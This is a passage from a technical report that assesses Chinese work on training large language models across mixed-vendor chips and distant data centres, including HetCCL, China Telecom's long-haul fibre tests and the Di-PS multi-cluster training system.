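The method depends on step 2, where HetCCL sends the 12 to A2, whose first position is free, instead of to A1, which holds the 4 it has to be added to. The two numbers are then on different chips of the same make, so A's library can add them with an ordinary command. If a maker has only one chip in the cluster, the method fails and HetCCL falls back on the main processor.

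Servers often have fewer network cards than chips, so HetCCL selects the chips closest to the cards, and only these "border" chips exchange data with the other maker's chips. The border chips form their own group in their maker's library (a border communicator), which does the addition in step 3.

The approach keeps traffic between makers low. With *C* groups of uniform chips and *n* bytes of gradients, each group sends about

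2 × *n* × (*C* − 1)/*C*

bytes to other groups. For two groups this is *n*, however many chips each contains. An ordinary ring through all the chips would send up to twice as much across each link between makers. The price is extra traffic within each group, where links are usually faster.

Every exchange runs only as fast as the group with the least total bandwidth, so if one maker has many more servers than the others, HetCCL splits that maker's servers into several groups of roughly equal bandwidth. The groups then pass data around in a ring.

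HetCCL also overlaps the steps, so chips can distribute one block of data within their group while the next block crosses between groups. If crossing takes 10 ms per block and distribution takes 4 ms, eight blocks take 112 ms without overlap and 84 ms with it.

### How fast the exchanges are

Wang and colleagues compared HetCCL with Gloo and with each maker's own library. The AllGather operation in the table below gives every chip a copy of all the chips' data, without summing it.

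| Operation | Hardware | Compared with | HetCCL's bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer between two chips | Nvidia and Vendor 3 | Gloo | More than 6 times |
| AllGather | Two servers, four pairs of makers | The slower maker's own library | 85.7–97.8% |
| AllReduce | Two servers, four pairs of makers | The slower maker's own library | Up to 70.8% |
| AllGather | 32 Nvidia A800s, treated as two groups | NCCL | 97.4% |
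| AllReduce | 32 Nvidia A800s, treated as two groups | NCCL | 59.1% |

In the paper's abstract, Wang and colleagues report a much larger advantage over Gloo, 17 to 19 times, but don't specify there which operation or pair of chips it applies to. Either figure is a large improvement, and the comparison was fair because they let Gloo use RDMA between the servers' main memories.

The HetCCL paper also reports that transfers between makers reached up to 91.4% of the slowest maker's hardware bandwidth. HetCCL can therefore use most of the available bandwidth, but that bandwidth may be low. Vendor 1's servers connect 16 chips through a single 100 Gbps card, while the Nvidia servers each have eight 200 Gbps cards. The gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB at two bytes each, and sending them through Vendor 1's single card would take at least 1.3 seconds.

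The last two rows of the table are the most informative because they compare HetCCL with NCCL on identical chips. HetCCL's division into groups barely reduces bandwidth for AllGather, but its AllReduce gets only 59% of NCCL's bandwidth. A gradient exchange that takes one second with NCCL would take about 1.7 seconds with HetCCL. AllReduce is slower because HetCCL has no addition program for each chip, and better network cards would not fix this.

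### What the training tests measured

The main training tests combined Nvidia chips with Vendor 1's. A 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 ran on 8 Nvidia and 16 Vendor 1 chips, and an 8-billion-parameter version ran on 16 Nvidia and 32 Vendor 1 chips. Using HetCCL instead of Gloo shortened training steps by 9.1% for the smaller model and 16.9% for the larger, equivalent to processing 10% and 20% more text per second.

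Both runs placed the boundary between makers at a pipeline stage, as H2 does. The Nvidia chips took 26 of the smaller model's 36 layers and 21 of the larger model's 32. Only activations and their gradients passed between the different makers' chips, so these speed-ups show the value of direct transfers but aren't evidence for or against the border-communicator method.

A second set of tests, with Nvidia and Vendor 3 chips, comes closer to testing that method. Some of its layouts put complete copies of the 8-billion-parameter model on both makers' chips, which then had to add up their gradients together. Wang and colleagues give the speeds relative to two Nvidia servers or two Vendor 3 servers. From these, one can work out the ratio used for H2, the mixed cluster's speed as a share of the sum of its parts:

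| Mixed cluster | Chips | Reported speed | Share of the sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server of each make | 16 | Steps 7.6% longer than on two Nvidia servers | 95% |
| Two servers of each make | 32 | 56% faster than two Nvidia servers, 64% faster than two Vendor 3 servers | 80% |
| Four servers of each make | 64 | Up to 51% faster than two of each | At most 60% |

That is a steep decline for such small clusters, but mixing chips may not be the main cause. The batch stayed at 512 samples, so each chip had less to compute between exchanges as the cluster grew, which would have made a uniform cluster less efficient too. Wang and colleagues did not test training on 32 or 64 chips of one make, so the effect of mixing cannot be separated from that of the fixed batch size.

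The HetCCL paper expects the library to help more with larger models and clusters, where communication takes up more of the time. That is plausible when HetCCL is compared with Gloo, but a slower AllReduce also matters more at that scale, so the gap between a mixed cluster and a uniform one could widen too. H2's pipeline layout still looks like the safer choice for a large model because it needs only direct transfers between different makers' chips. HetCCL's AllReduce would be more useful for extending ETH's method to chips from different makers.

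Wang and colleagues report speeds but not training losses, so their tests also don't show whether passing sums between different makers' chips affects the finished model. HetCCL adds no failure handling of its own, which is tolerable with 64 chips but a serious omission with thousands, where breakdowns are routine. Because the paper doesn't name three of the makers, a buyer can't tell which Chinese chips the results apply to, or whether Huawei's are among them.

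### The academy's open software

FlagOS, the Beijing academy's open-source software for AI chips, includes a communication library, FlagCX, that works much like HetCCL. According to FlagOS, FlagCX combines direct RDMA transfers between accelerators' memories with each maker's own collective library. Wang and colleagues state that HetCCL is publicly available but omit the link to keep their paper anonymous for review. FlagCX is very probably the public version of HetCCL, or at least a closely related library.

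The method is therefore more than a laboratory prototype. FlagOS lists FlagCX as one of four core libraries in version 2.0, alongside FlagScale, which manages training and serving and builds on open-source programs such as Megatron-LM. Developers can use FlagCX through PyTorch or PaddlePaddle, Baidu's equivalent. None of this documentation identifies a large model trained on mixed chips with FlagCX, so it shows that the software is available but not that anyone has used it at scale.

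In April 2026, FlagCX supported eleven makers' libraries, and all except Huawei's HCCL could take part in an AllReduce across makers. HCCL worked only between Huawei chips. Huawei is by far the largest Chinese supplier, so Chinese developers could not use FlagCX for the most obvious mixture, Huawei's Ascend chips with Nvidia ones.

### The Nanhu framework and its trillion-parameter claim

The Nanhu Computing Framework, built by the Chinese research institute Zhejiang Lab (China Daily, 2025), won one of the World Internet Conference's technology awards in Wuzhen on 6 November 2025. The conference describes a system with many of the same parts as H2 and HetCCL. It divides pipelines unevenly, searches for a good layout automatically and has its own library for direct RDMA communication between different makers' accelerators. The conference credits Nanhu as the first to achieve this kind of collective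 communication. Wang and colleagues make a similar claim for HetCCL, qualified with "to the best of our knowledge".

According to the conference, Nanhu supports training on mixed accelerators and has been "successfully applied to the training of trillion-parameter large language models". The conference also reports 97% availability on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, and that language-model jobs spend 98.1% of their time on useful training.

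The description doesn't clearly state that a trillion-parameter model was trained on a mixture of chips. A single run that combined everything described would far exceed anything in the published papers on mixed chips. The description names no model or chip, and gives neither the number of chips of each type nor the amount of training text. Training compute can't be calculated without the amount of text, and the parameter count is a poor substitute because a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model might use only a few per cent of its parameters for each token. A developer can also "apply" a framework to a short trial as well as to a full run.

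The award adds little independent support. The conference lists "Zhijiang Lab", another spelling of the same institute's name, among its founders. A review committee chose the winners from more than 420 submissions, but the conference published no test results with its description. Nanhu may well work as described, since H2 and HetCCL show that each of the main techniques is feasible. Without a technical report, the trillion-parameter claim is not enough to show that mixed-chip training has reached that scale.

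## One training run over long-distance fibre, and the national computing network

In synchronous multi-site training, the sites exchange data at every training step, as the chips in one cluster do. The finished model should therefore match one trained at a single site, apart from small rounding differences, and the main drawback of distance is slower training. Unlike two-stage optimisation, this method leaves the training procedure unchanged, but it needs very good fibre. Telecom operators own such fibre, and China Telecom has run the largest published Chinese test.

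### Delay and bandwidth

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre of optical fibre, so it takes about 7.5 ms to travel 1,500 km and 10 ms to travel 2,000 km. Bandwidth is a separate limit, which an operator can raise by adding equipment.

The usual test model is GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, so its gradients take up 350 GB at 16 bits each. If two sites hold complete copies of the model and each first sums its own gradients, each must send the other 350 GB per step. At 40% utilisation, 1,024 chips as fast as Nvidia's A100 would take about 26 seconds to compute one step with GPT-3's original batch of 3.2 million tokens.

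| Link between the sites | Time to send 350 GB | Compared with 26 s of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbps | 280 s | 11 times as long |
| 100 Gbps | 28 s | About as long |
| 800 Gbps | 3.5 s | 13% |
| 3.2 Tbps | 0.9 s | 3% |

The delay matters much less for this kind of traffic. With 16 copies of the model in an ordinary ring, the exchange takes 30 rounds, so 1,500 km of fibre adds about 0.2 seconds.

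Software can hide part of the exchange by sending the gradients of one layer while the chips still compute those of the next. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) simulated this for GPT-3 at two sites between 0.3 and 1,000 km apart. The overlap shrank considerably with distance. Hollow-core fibre, which carries light faster because the light passes through air instead of glass, allowed the sites to be up to 50% farther apart. Distance reduced the overlap less for larger models and slower chips, because they spend more time computing for each byte they send.

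Slow chips therefore make a multi-site run look more efficient, so a high percentage in a Chinese test may partly reflect slow chips. Bigger clusters make it look less efficient. Ten times as many chips working on the same batch would finish the computing in 2.6 seconds, and sending the gradients would take a third of that time even over a 3.2 Tbps link.

### Pipelines across the gap

The other option is to run one pipeline through both sites, so that only activations and their gradients cross between them. For GPT-3, each sequence of 2,048 tokens produces about 50 MB of activations at a stage boundary. A batch of 3.2 million tokens therefore sends about 77 GB in each direction, less than a quarter of the weight-gradient traffic, and spreads it over the whole training step.

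The drawback is that delay now affects every micro-batch. In the common schedule, each stage alternates between a forward pass for one micro-batch and a backward pass for an earlier one. If the gradients for the backward pass arrive late, the stage sits idle, and the gap recurs with each micro-batch. Dai and colleagues fill these gaps in GeoPipe by having the stage start extra forward passes before the regular alternation begins. The delay that this hides is

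ΔN × (T_F + T_B) / 2

where ΔN is the number of extra forward passes, and T_F and T_B are the times for one forward and one backward pass. If these take 50 and 100 ms, a single extra micro-batch hides 75 ms, ten times the delay of 1,500 km of fibre. Most of that allowance is available for pushing the data through a narrow link. The price is more memory for stored activations.

Dai and colleagues tested GeoPipe on 64 Ascend 910B chips in three regions, with 3.2 Tbps links over 120 km and Llama 2 models of 13 and 72 billion parameters. GeoPipe cut the share of idle time by up to 78.91%, but training steps became only about 9.1% shorter because idle time was already a small part of each step. The baseline was the ordinary schedule over the same links, so the results don't show how much speed is lost compared with training at a single site. Dai and colleagues measured speed and did not train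 a model to completion.

Engineers disagree about which traffic to send between sites. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) keeps each complete copy of the model within one data-centre building or a smaller zone and sends only gradients between buildings, which it says is the traffic that best tolerates delay. Those buildings have far more bandwidth between them than most distant sites could get. *CrossPipe* (2025) models delay and bandwidth together and plans the pipeline and any gradient exchange in one schedule, which seems the more general approach.

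Packet loss is a further problem, because RDMA works well only if almost no data gets lost, and distance makes congestion harder to control. On an 800 Gbps link, the sender transmits 120 MB before it can receive the first reply over 120 km, and 2 GB over 2,000 km. If the receiver signals the sender to slow down, all of that data still arrives and has to be buffered. Dai and colleagues therefore used transport equipment with large buffers. When they deliberately halved the speed of one switch port, the link lost no packets.

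### China Telecom's tests over 120 and 500 km

China Telecom says it trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 1,024 GPUs over 120 km of installed fibre (*China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*, Developing Telecoms). It reports more than 95% of single-site speed with either pipeline or gradient traffic.

Both data centres are in Tianjin, less than 120 km apart. Engineers made up the 120 km by looping the signal between them several times, which reproduces the delay of a route that long.

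Fault tests showed that losing one 800 Gbps wavelength (one colour of light in the fibre) could reduce computing efficiency by more than 40%. A break of over 100 ms could slow training badly or stop it, so the company set up the network to reroute traffic within 50 ms.

*Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) probably describes the same installation. The team, from China Telecom and Huawei, also used 1,024 GPUs and a distance of 120 km. Their communication system kept the performance loss to 3%. It prioritises urgent packets, adjusts traffic for individual servers and uses a modified form of halving and doubling, an AllReduce method. In the standard form, each chip exchanges half its data with one partner, then a quarter with another, then an eighth, and later reverses the process. The order of partners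 therefore determines how much data crosses the long link. With eight chips, exchanging data with the distant partner in the third round instead of the first cuts the traffic across that link to a quarter.

A later test trained a model with 177 billion parameters over a 500 km loop between Tianjin and Beijing, again on 1,024 GPUs. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* reports that training ran at 97–99% of the speed of a single site. The GPUs had a combined network bandwidth of 102.4 Tbps, 32 times the 3.2 Tbps of the link between sites.

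These results are believable because exchanging gradients over 3.2 Tbps takes about 3% of a step even without overlap, according to the estimate in the table above. The 500 km result is also at least as good as the 120 km one, so bandwidth and software probably matter more than distance at this range.

China Telecom calls the 500 km test a "pilot commercial deployment", and Lei and colleagues call theirs the first production deployment of cross-site training. But the published results cover speed and reliability, and neither account names a finished model. Training GPT-3 on its original 300 billion tokens would take about a month on chips like those assumed above, so a complete run was feasible, but there is no evidence that China Telecom carried one out.

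### The 2,000 km test and the Future Network Test Facility

The most detailed results over a longer distance come from *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by Purple Mountain Laboratories, a research institute in Nanjing. The team trained an enlarged version of the open model Mixtral, with 101 billion parameters, over links of more than 2,000 km using only 24 Nvidia H20s. The model ran as one pipeline of six stages, so no gradients had to be added up between sites.

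| Run | Time per step | Share of single-site speed |
|---|---|---|
| One site, batch of 30 sequences | 60.7 s | 100% |
| Two sites | 68.4 s | 89% |
| Two sites, communication overlapped with computation | 64.4 s | 94% |
| Two sites, competing traffic on an ordinary network | 171.1 s | 35% |
| Two sites, competing traffic on a "deterministic" network | 70.2 s | 86% |
| Two sites, link limited to 400 Mbps | 185.3 s | 33% |
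| One site, batch of 128 sequences | 210.4 s | 100% |
| Two sites, batch of 128 sequences | 214.8 s | 98% |

A deterministic network guarantees a connection's bandwidth and delay regardless of other traffic on the line. The tests with competing traffic support using one, because congestion on a shared line did far more damage than 2,000 km of fibre.

The link carried very little traffic, however. Mixtral's layers are 4,096 numbers wide, so a batch of 30 sequences requires sending about 4 GB each way, or roughly half a gigabit per second averaged over the step. Training two full copies of the model and adding up their gradients would have required sending about 200 GB. A thousand chips running the same kind of pipeline would need more than 40 times as much bandwidth as 24 chips, which a good long-distance link could still supply.

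As with H2, batch size has a large effect. The 98% run did not use overlap and differed from the 89% run only in its larger batch.

In another run, Zhou and colleagues trained on mixed chips across two sites. They added four cards from the Chinese maker Iluvatar CoreX at one site and reached 95% of the single-site speed per chip. The baseline was the H20s alone, so this figure is not comparable with H2's, which was measured against the sum of the parts.

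At the larger batch size, the two-site system processed about 9,800 tokens per second. At that rate, two trillion tokens would take six and a half years, so these were clearly tests of speed. Zhou and colleagues are mainly interested in post-training, in which a company adapts an existing model to its own data using a few dozen chips for a few days.

The 98% figure became much better known after the Future Network Test Facility passed its national acceptance review on 3 December 2025. Reporting from the event for Science and Technology Daily, Jin (2025) wrote in *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* that computing pooled over 2,000 km can reach 98% of the efficiency of one data centre. The article also includes statements from the project's head, Liu Yunjie. The distance and percentage match those in the white paper, which comes from the same research community, so the source is very probably the test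 on 24 chips.

English-language coverage went further, as in Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer*. The network is a research facility with 55,000 km of optical links in 40 cities. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes it as infrastructure for testing new network designs. It can connect computing centres, but the length of its fibre does not show how many accelerators could work on one model.

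At the opening, the facility moved 72 TB of telescope data in about 1.6 hours, compared with 699 days over the conventional internet. That works out at 100 Gbps against less than 10 Mbps, so the comparison is with a very slow connection. In a fairer demonstration, the deterministic channel ran at 50 Gbps and the ordinary one at 42 Gbps. When engineers added competing traffic, the deterministic channel kept its speed while the ordinary one fell below 1 Gbps.

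Liu also said that a model with over 100 billion parameters needs more than 500,000 training steps, that each step takes about 16 seconds on the facility, and that congestion on an ordinary network would add over 20 seconds per step. At those rates, 500,000 steps would take about three months on the facility, and congestion would add nearly four months. These totals are projections from the time per step, and Jin's article does not mention a model that completed that many steps.

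### From Shanghai to Jinan

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which built H2, announced a link of about 1,500 km between computing centres in Shanghai and Jinan. According to PANews' *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory releases ultra-large-scale cross-domain mixed training technology solution* (2025), relaying Xinhua Finance, the laboratory's DeepLink software supports long, stable training of models with hundreds of billions of parameters across several sites on mixed chips. The laboratory had also connected centres in Beijing, Guizhou and elsewhere.

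The two cities are only about 730 km apart in a straight line, so 1,500 km is presumably the length of the fibre route. The announcement does not give the speed relative to a single site or the number of chips, and it does not mention a finished model. Zhou and colleagues, who work on the same problem, complained that Chinese groups had disclosed very little detail about this test and others like it.

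It isn't clear whether the Shanghai–Jinan training was synchronous. The laboratory's later system, Di-PS, uses two-stage optimisation, and the earlier test may have too. The announcement is reasonable evidence that the laboratory connected the sites and ran some training on them, but it provides no evidence about efficiency over 1,500 km.

### Was China first?

In September 2024, several outlets reported that China was the first country to train one generative AI model across multiple data centres. Windows Central's *China is "the first to train a single generative AI model* (2024) traces this to a post on X by Patrick Moorhead, an American technology analyst. He said he had learned it at an industry meeting, in a conversation with "a very large company" under a non-disclosure agreement. The article links his claim to separate reports that Chinese researchers combine chips of different brands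 in one cluster.

Moorhead may have accurately repeated what he heard, but he gave no company, model, distance or result. The claim is almost certainly wrong if taken literally, because Google introduced Gemini 1.5, which was trained in more than one data centre, in February 2024. Smaller experiments came earlier. *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments* (2022) describes runs on 32 Nvidia A40s in two American regions, with a delay of 21.8 ms and bandwidth of less than 4 Gbps between them. Models like GPT-3, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, trained at 26–30% of the chips' peak speed.

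American plans for much larger runs were also public. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) had described OpenAI's plans three weeks before Moorhead's post. Nvidia has since built support for training across distant data centres into its software. A Chinese company could still have been the first to train one model on several makers' chips at several sites, but nobody has published evidence of that from 2024.

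### The national computing network

In 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, launched a project to combine the country's computing resources into one network. Part of that project is *East Data, West Computing*, a national programme to move data storage and processing to western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes both.

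Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, leads one part of this project with Huawei. Its China Computing Net (C2NET) connects AI computing centres and supercomputers with different kinds of chips. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, compared it to an electricity grid, where customers pay for the power they use and don't care where it was generated. The National Supercomputing Internet also connects supercomputing centres, and one of its core nodes, in Zhengzhou, now includes the Sugon 8000 cluster.

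According to Zhou and colleagues, a policy document from the end of 2023 called for ways to connect and schedule computing resources that differ in owner, chip type and location. They describe China's supply of advanced AI computing as "few, mixed and scattered". They say it is scattered because local governments' building projects have spread the chips among many cities.

### Sending jobs to sites, or one job to several sites

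Most of the network's software sends each job to a suitable site. The Xirang platform of China Telecom's cloud business schedules computing from the company's own centres and from other owners, according to Tianyi Cloud's *国云焕新 打出智算“组合拳” 共赢AI新时代* (2024). Cheng and Dong (2026) reported in *上海人工智能实验室发布超智融合算力平台 破解科研算力孤岛难题* that Shanghai AI Laboratory launched a platform in March 2026 that does the same for supercomputers and AI centres. Shanghai's government has set up another platform to connect schedulers in the Yangtze Delta, according to the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission.

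China Electronics News' *中国移动围绕三大方向发布算力网络十大策源技术* (2025) reports that China Mobile transferred data over 5,000 km at 70 Gbps. At that rate, a terabyte takes about two minutes, which is fast enough to deliver training text, but exchanging GPT-3's gradients would take 40 seconds at every step.

The two uses can share one scheduler, but tests by Zhou and colleagues illustrate how they differ. The researchers asked for three servers with eight H20s each, and the job waited because no site had three free. When they allowed the scheduler to combine sites with different owners, it offered a suitable pair, but another user took some of the chips first. The job could start only after the scheduler displaced lower-priority work.

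Separate ownership makes a multi-site run hard to schedule, however good the fibre is, because all parts of the run must start together but each centre manages its own queue. Suppose one job holds chips in Hangzhou while it waits for chips in Qingyang, and another holds the Qingyang chips while it waits for Hangzhou. Neither can start, and both sets of chips sit idle. Zhou and colleagues propose a coordinator that keeps one common order for all the queues and displaces other jobs only when every part of the new one is ready to run. Centres would have to let an outsider rearrange their queues, and their agreement may be harder to get than bandwidth.

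### Idle capacity and plans for 2026

There appears to be no reliable national figure for how much of China's AI computing capacity is idle. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) says that use varies widely between centres, and that those built mainly by local governments or state-owned platforms in particular need improvement. This suggests that some capacity is wasted, but does not show how much.

Pooling idle chips may not make them useful for the largest models. CAICT says training a large general model from scratch needs a cluster of 10,000 advanced chips. A small centre with around 100 petaflops, the peak output of about 270 Ascend 910Bs, can serve models, or train and adapt those with up to roughly ten billion parameters.

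China's development guidelines for 2026 list the national computing network among six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and electricity, according to Global Times (2026). The network is laid out as eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters. A national monitoring and scheduling platform has connected to about 70% of the country's AI computing resources, although Global Times does not say how much of this the platform can assign to users. Installed AI computing capacity at the end of March was 2.5 times that of a year earlier.

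Work has also begun on a second domestic system with 100,000 accelerators. The government is therefore building very large single clusters while also connecting scattered ones. None of these announcements sets a date in 2026 or later for training one large model across several hubs.

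## A 100-billion-parameter model trained on nine clusters: Di-PS

Di-PS is a system for training one model on several clusters that run at different speeds and exchange data only about every two hours. Li and colleagues used it to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens in 33 days, with up to nine clusters and about 10,000 chips at a time. Unlike the long-distance fibre tests, which measured speed, this run produced a finished model with benchmark scores. The paper appeared in May 2026 at NSDI, a peer-reviewed conference on networked systems.

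Seven of the 13 authors work at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also built H2. Five work at the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university, including one of the two joint first authors and one of the two corresponding authors. The last author is at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The paper doesn't disclose who owns the clusters or what the model is for. The paper is therefore evidence that a military university helped develop the method, but not that the military uses the model.

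### How two-stage optimisation works

The method goes back to DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Every cluster starts a round with the same parameters, θ. Cluster *i* then takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own data, the inner steps. In the simplest form, each one changes the cluster's copy by

θᵢ ← θᵢ − γ × gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient and γ is the inner learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After *H* steps, the system works out how far the cluster has moved:

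Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

This difference is the pseudo-gradient, so called because the outer step treats it as if it were a gradient. With *N* clusters and an outer learning rate Γ, the outer step is

θ ← θ − Γ × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

Suppose a parameter starts at 10 and two clusters move it to 9 and 9.4. The pseudo-gradients are 1 and 0.6, and their average is 0.8. If Γ is 1, the new shared value is 9.2, the plain average of the two copies. Li and colleagues set Γ to 0.7 in most of their tests, which would give 9.44 here. Both clusters then start the next round from the new shared value.

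In practice both stages use more elaborate rules. The inner steps use AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. The outer step uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. With Δ as the average pseudo-gradient, *m* as the accumulated movement and β as the share that carries over, the outer step becomes

m ← β × m + Δ
θ ← θ − Γ × (β × m + Δ)

Momentum speeds up progress in directions on which successive rounds agree. Douillard and colleagues found that it worked much better than plain averaging.

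The main test trained a 150-million-parameter model on eight workers that exchanged data every 500 steps. It reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of data reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. Exchanging data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. However, the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, and most runs started from a model that had already been trained for 24,000 steps.

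Douillard and colleagues also pointed out that each cluster could use a different type of chip. Di-PS mixes chips between clusters but not within a cluster. Only parameters pass between clusters, so Di-PS needs neither H2's mixed pipeline nor HetCCL's AllReduce.

### Why fast clusters can't simply carry on

In the original method, every cluster takes the same number of steps, so the fast ones wait for the slowest. In an asynchronous version, each cluster updates the shared model as soon as it finishes, collects the new parameters and starts again. This keeps all the chips busy but tends to produce a worse model.

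One reason is that a slow cluster's pseudo-gradient is stale. It shows how to improve the version of the shared model that the cluster started from, but faster clusters have changed the model several times since then.

Momentum causes a less obvious problem. *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling* (Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues, 2024) isolated it by giving four workers the same speed, so that none fell behind. The server still applied their updates one after another instead of averaging them, and the perplexity of a 20-million-parameter model was 44.27, compared with 41.35 for the synchronous version.

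Their algebra helps to explain the gap. Suppose four workers return the same pseudo-gradient, *g*. If the server averages them first, the new information moves the model by (1 + β) × *g*, in units of the outer learning rate. If it applies them in turn, each update also feeds the momentum behind the next, and the total is

(4 + 4β + 3β² + 2β³ + β⁴) × *g*

With β at 0.8, that is 10.6 × *g* instead of 1.8 × *g*, so the model moves nearly six times as far on the same evidence. A lower learning rate would shorten the step, but momentum from earlier rounds would still fade too quickly, to 41% of its old value instead of 80%.

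Liu and colleagues tried several existing remedies, such as giving stale updates less weight or discarding the oldest, but none matched synchronous training. They then developed a method that did match it, which changes the momentum only once every few updates received and gives slower workers fewer steps so that all finish at about the same time. They tested it on models with up to 150 million parameters.

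Li and colleagues found a more serious failure when training a 1-billion-parameter model on four simulated clusters. The clusters' speeds differed by up to 10, 20, 30 or 40%, and plain asynchronous DiLoCo failed to converge at all four settings. Liu and colleagues' models learned less well but did not break down, possibly because they had already had ordinary training.

### A central server instead of an AllReduce

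In earlier systems of this kind, each cluster kept its own copy of the outer optimiser, and the clusters combined their changes with an AllReduce, which runs at the speed of the slowest link. Di-PS instead uses a parameter server, a central store that holds the shared model, receives each cluster's parameters and returns the updated ones. With this design, a slow connection mainly delays the cluster that uses it.

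The server has to be large. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the shared model and the outer optimiser's data take up 1,600 GB, and incoming parameters need at least another 400 GB. Li and colleagues therefore divided the model by layers among 16 ordinary CPU machines, the follower servers. A leader server holds no parameters and only coordinates the others. An exchange has five steps:

1. A cluster that has finished its inner steps asks the leader for permission to send.
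2. The leader works out which machine in the cluster should send which layers to which follower, and in what order.
3. The cluster pushes its parameters to the followers.
4. The followers check the changes, combine them and take the outer step.
5. The cluster pulls the new parameters and resumes training.

In step 2, the leader never lets two machines send to the same follower at once. It also plans each cluster's transfer separately, so a new cluster can start sending without the leader replanning the others. The leader's messages are tiny and travel separately from the parameters. In a three-day test with 16 clusters, the leader handled an average of 1.35 messages per second.

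Converting the parameters to and from a form suitable for the network took up to 40% of the time in early versions. The followers now do this while other layers are still arriving. This and other improvements make the outer step 1.21 times as fast.

### The grace time

The followers can't accept new parameters while they update the model or send it out. The leader therefore delays each update briefly, in case another cluster is about to finish. The length of this grace time, τ, is a compromise between waiting for nobody and making a late cluster sit through the whole update. Li and colleagues write the expected cost as

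τ + C × e^(−λτ)

where λ is the average rate at which clusters arrive and *C* is the time a late cluster loses. The cost is lowest at τ = ln(Cλ) / λ, and Di-PS estimates both quantities as it runs.

In production, nine clusters each report every two hours, so a report arrives every 800 seconds on average, and an update and pull take up to 245 seconds. With these figures, the formula gives a negative best τ, so the leader should not wait at all. A grace time is useful only when clusters tend to report in groups, as several identical ones might.

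Waiting also improves learning, because the server can average the updates it collects instead of applying them one by one. The best evidence comes from a similar system at Google, which the Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, tested on two types of Google's own TPU chips. The model had 2 billion parameters and eight groups of chips trained it:

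| Rule for updating | Useful working time | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Update whenever one is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Update when one is ready, after a short grace time | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The short wait recovered nearly all the lost quality without leaving any chips idle.

### Filtering and weighting the updates

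Before each outer step, Di-PS checks for unusually large changes. It adds up the size of each cluster's pseudo-gradient across the followers, *G*, and calculates a score:

E = (G − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are running estimates of the average size and its spread that give each new value a weight of 2%. If a cluster's score is more than three times the highest recent score, the leader leaves that cluster out of the update. This check is easier with a central server, which takes part in every exchange and so has the full history even when clusters join or leave.

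The idea comes from EDiT (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a training method from the Chinese company Ant Group. EDiT rejects a change when its score exceeds 3, whereas the limit in Di-PS depends on recent scores. If the highest recent score is 1.5, Di-PS rejects a cluster's change only when its score exceeds 4.5.

Di-PS then averages the remaining pseudo-gradients, weighted by the number of tokens each cluster has processed:

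δ = (T₁Δ₁ + T₂Δ₂ + …) / (T₁ + T₂ + …)

A cluster that has processed 600 million tokens therefore has three times the influence of one that has processed 200 million. If the size of the result exceeds 1, Di-PS scales it down to 1.

It is unclear how much the filter contributes. When Li and colleagues raised its threshold from three times the highest recent score to ten, which should disable it almost entirely, training became stable slightly later but still converged. The grace time, the weighting and the limit on step size may therefore matter more, but no experiment removes them one at a time.

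Di-PS also has two conflicting definitions of a late cluster's change, Δ. The convergence proof measures it from the model the cluster started with, while the pseudo-code measures it from the current shared model. Suppose the fast cluster has already moved the parameter that started at 10 to a shared value of 9 when the slow one returns 9.4. Under the proof's definition, the slow cluster contributes a further reduction of 0.6. Under the pseudo-code's, Δ is −0.4 and the update pushes the value back up, partly undoing the fast cluster's work.

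The second definition would explain why a filter based on size also catches stale updates, since a cluster's distance from the shared model grows as it falls behind. In early small tests, clusters more than 100 times slower than others kept producing updates that the server never accepted.

The proof itself offers limited reassurance. It shows that the error falls at a rate of

O(τ/T + σ/√T)

where *T* is the number of outer steps, τ is now the delay of the updates and σ is the noise in the gradients. The effect of the delay therefore fades faster than the effect of the noise. However, the proof covers a version with plain gradient steps and no momentum, and momentum is where Liu and colleagues located much of the problem.

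### Controlled tests

The clusters used to compare Di-PS with other methods were small, some with only one chip. One set-up had 16 real clusters with 86 Nvidia chips in total, ranging from a single A100 to groups of 16 old gaming cards. The fastest cluster was 8.18 times as fast as the slowest. The other two set-ups each had 16 identical clusters, with artificial delays of up to the length of a training step. Each cluster had one H800 in the set-up for a 1-billion-parameter model and eight in the set-up for a 14-billion-parameter model. One cluster had a link of 1, 5 or 10 Gbps, and the others had 10 Gbps links.

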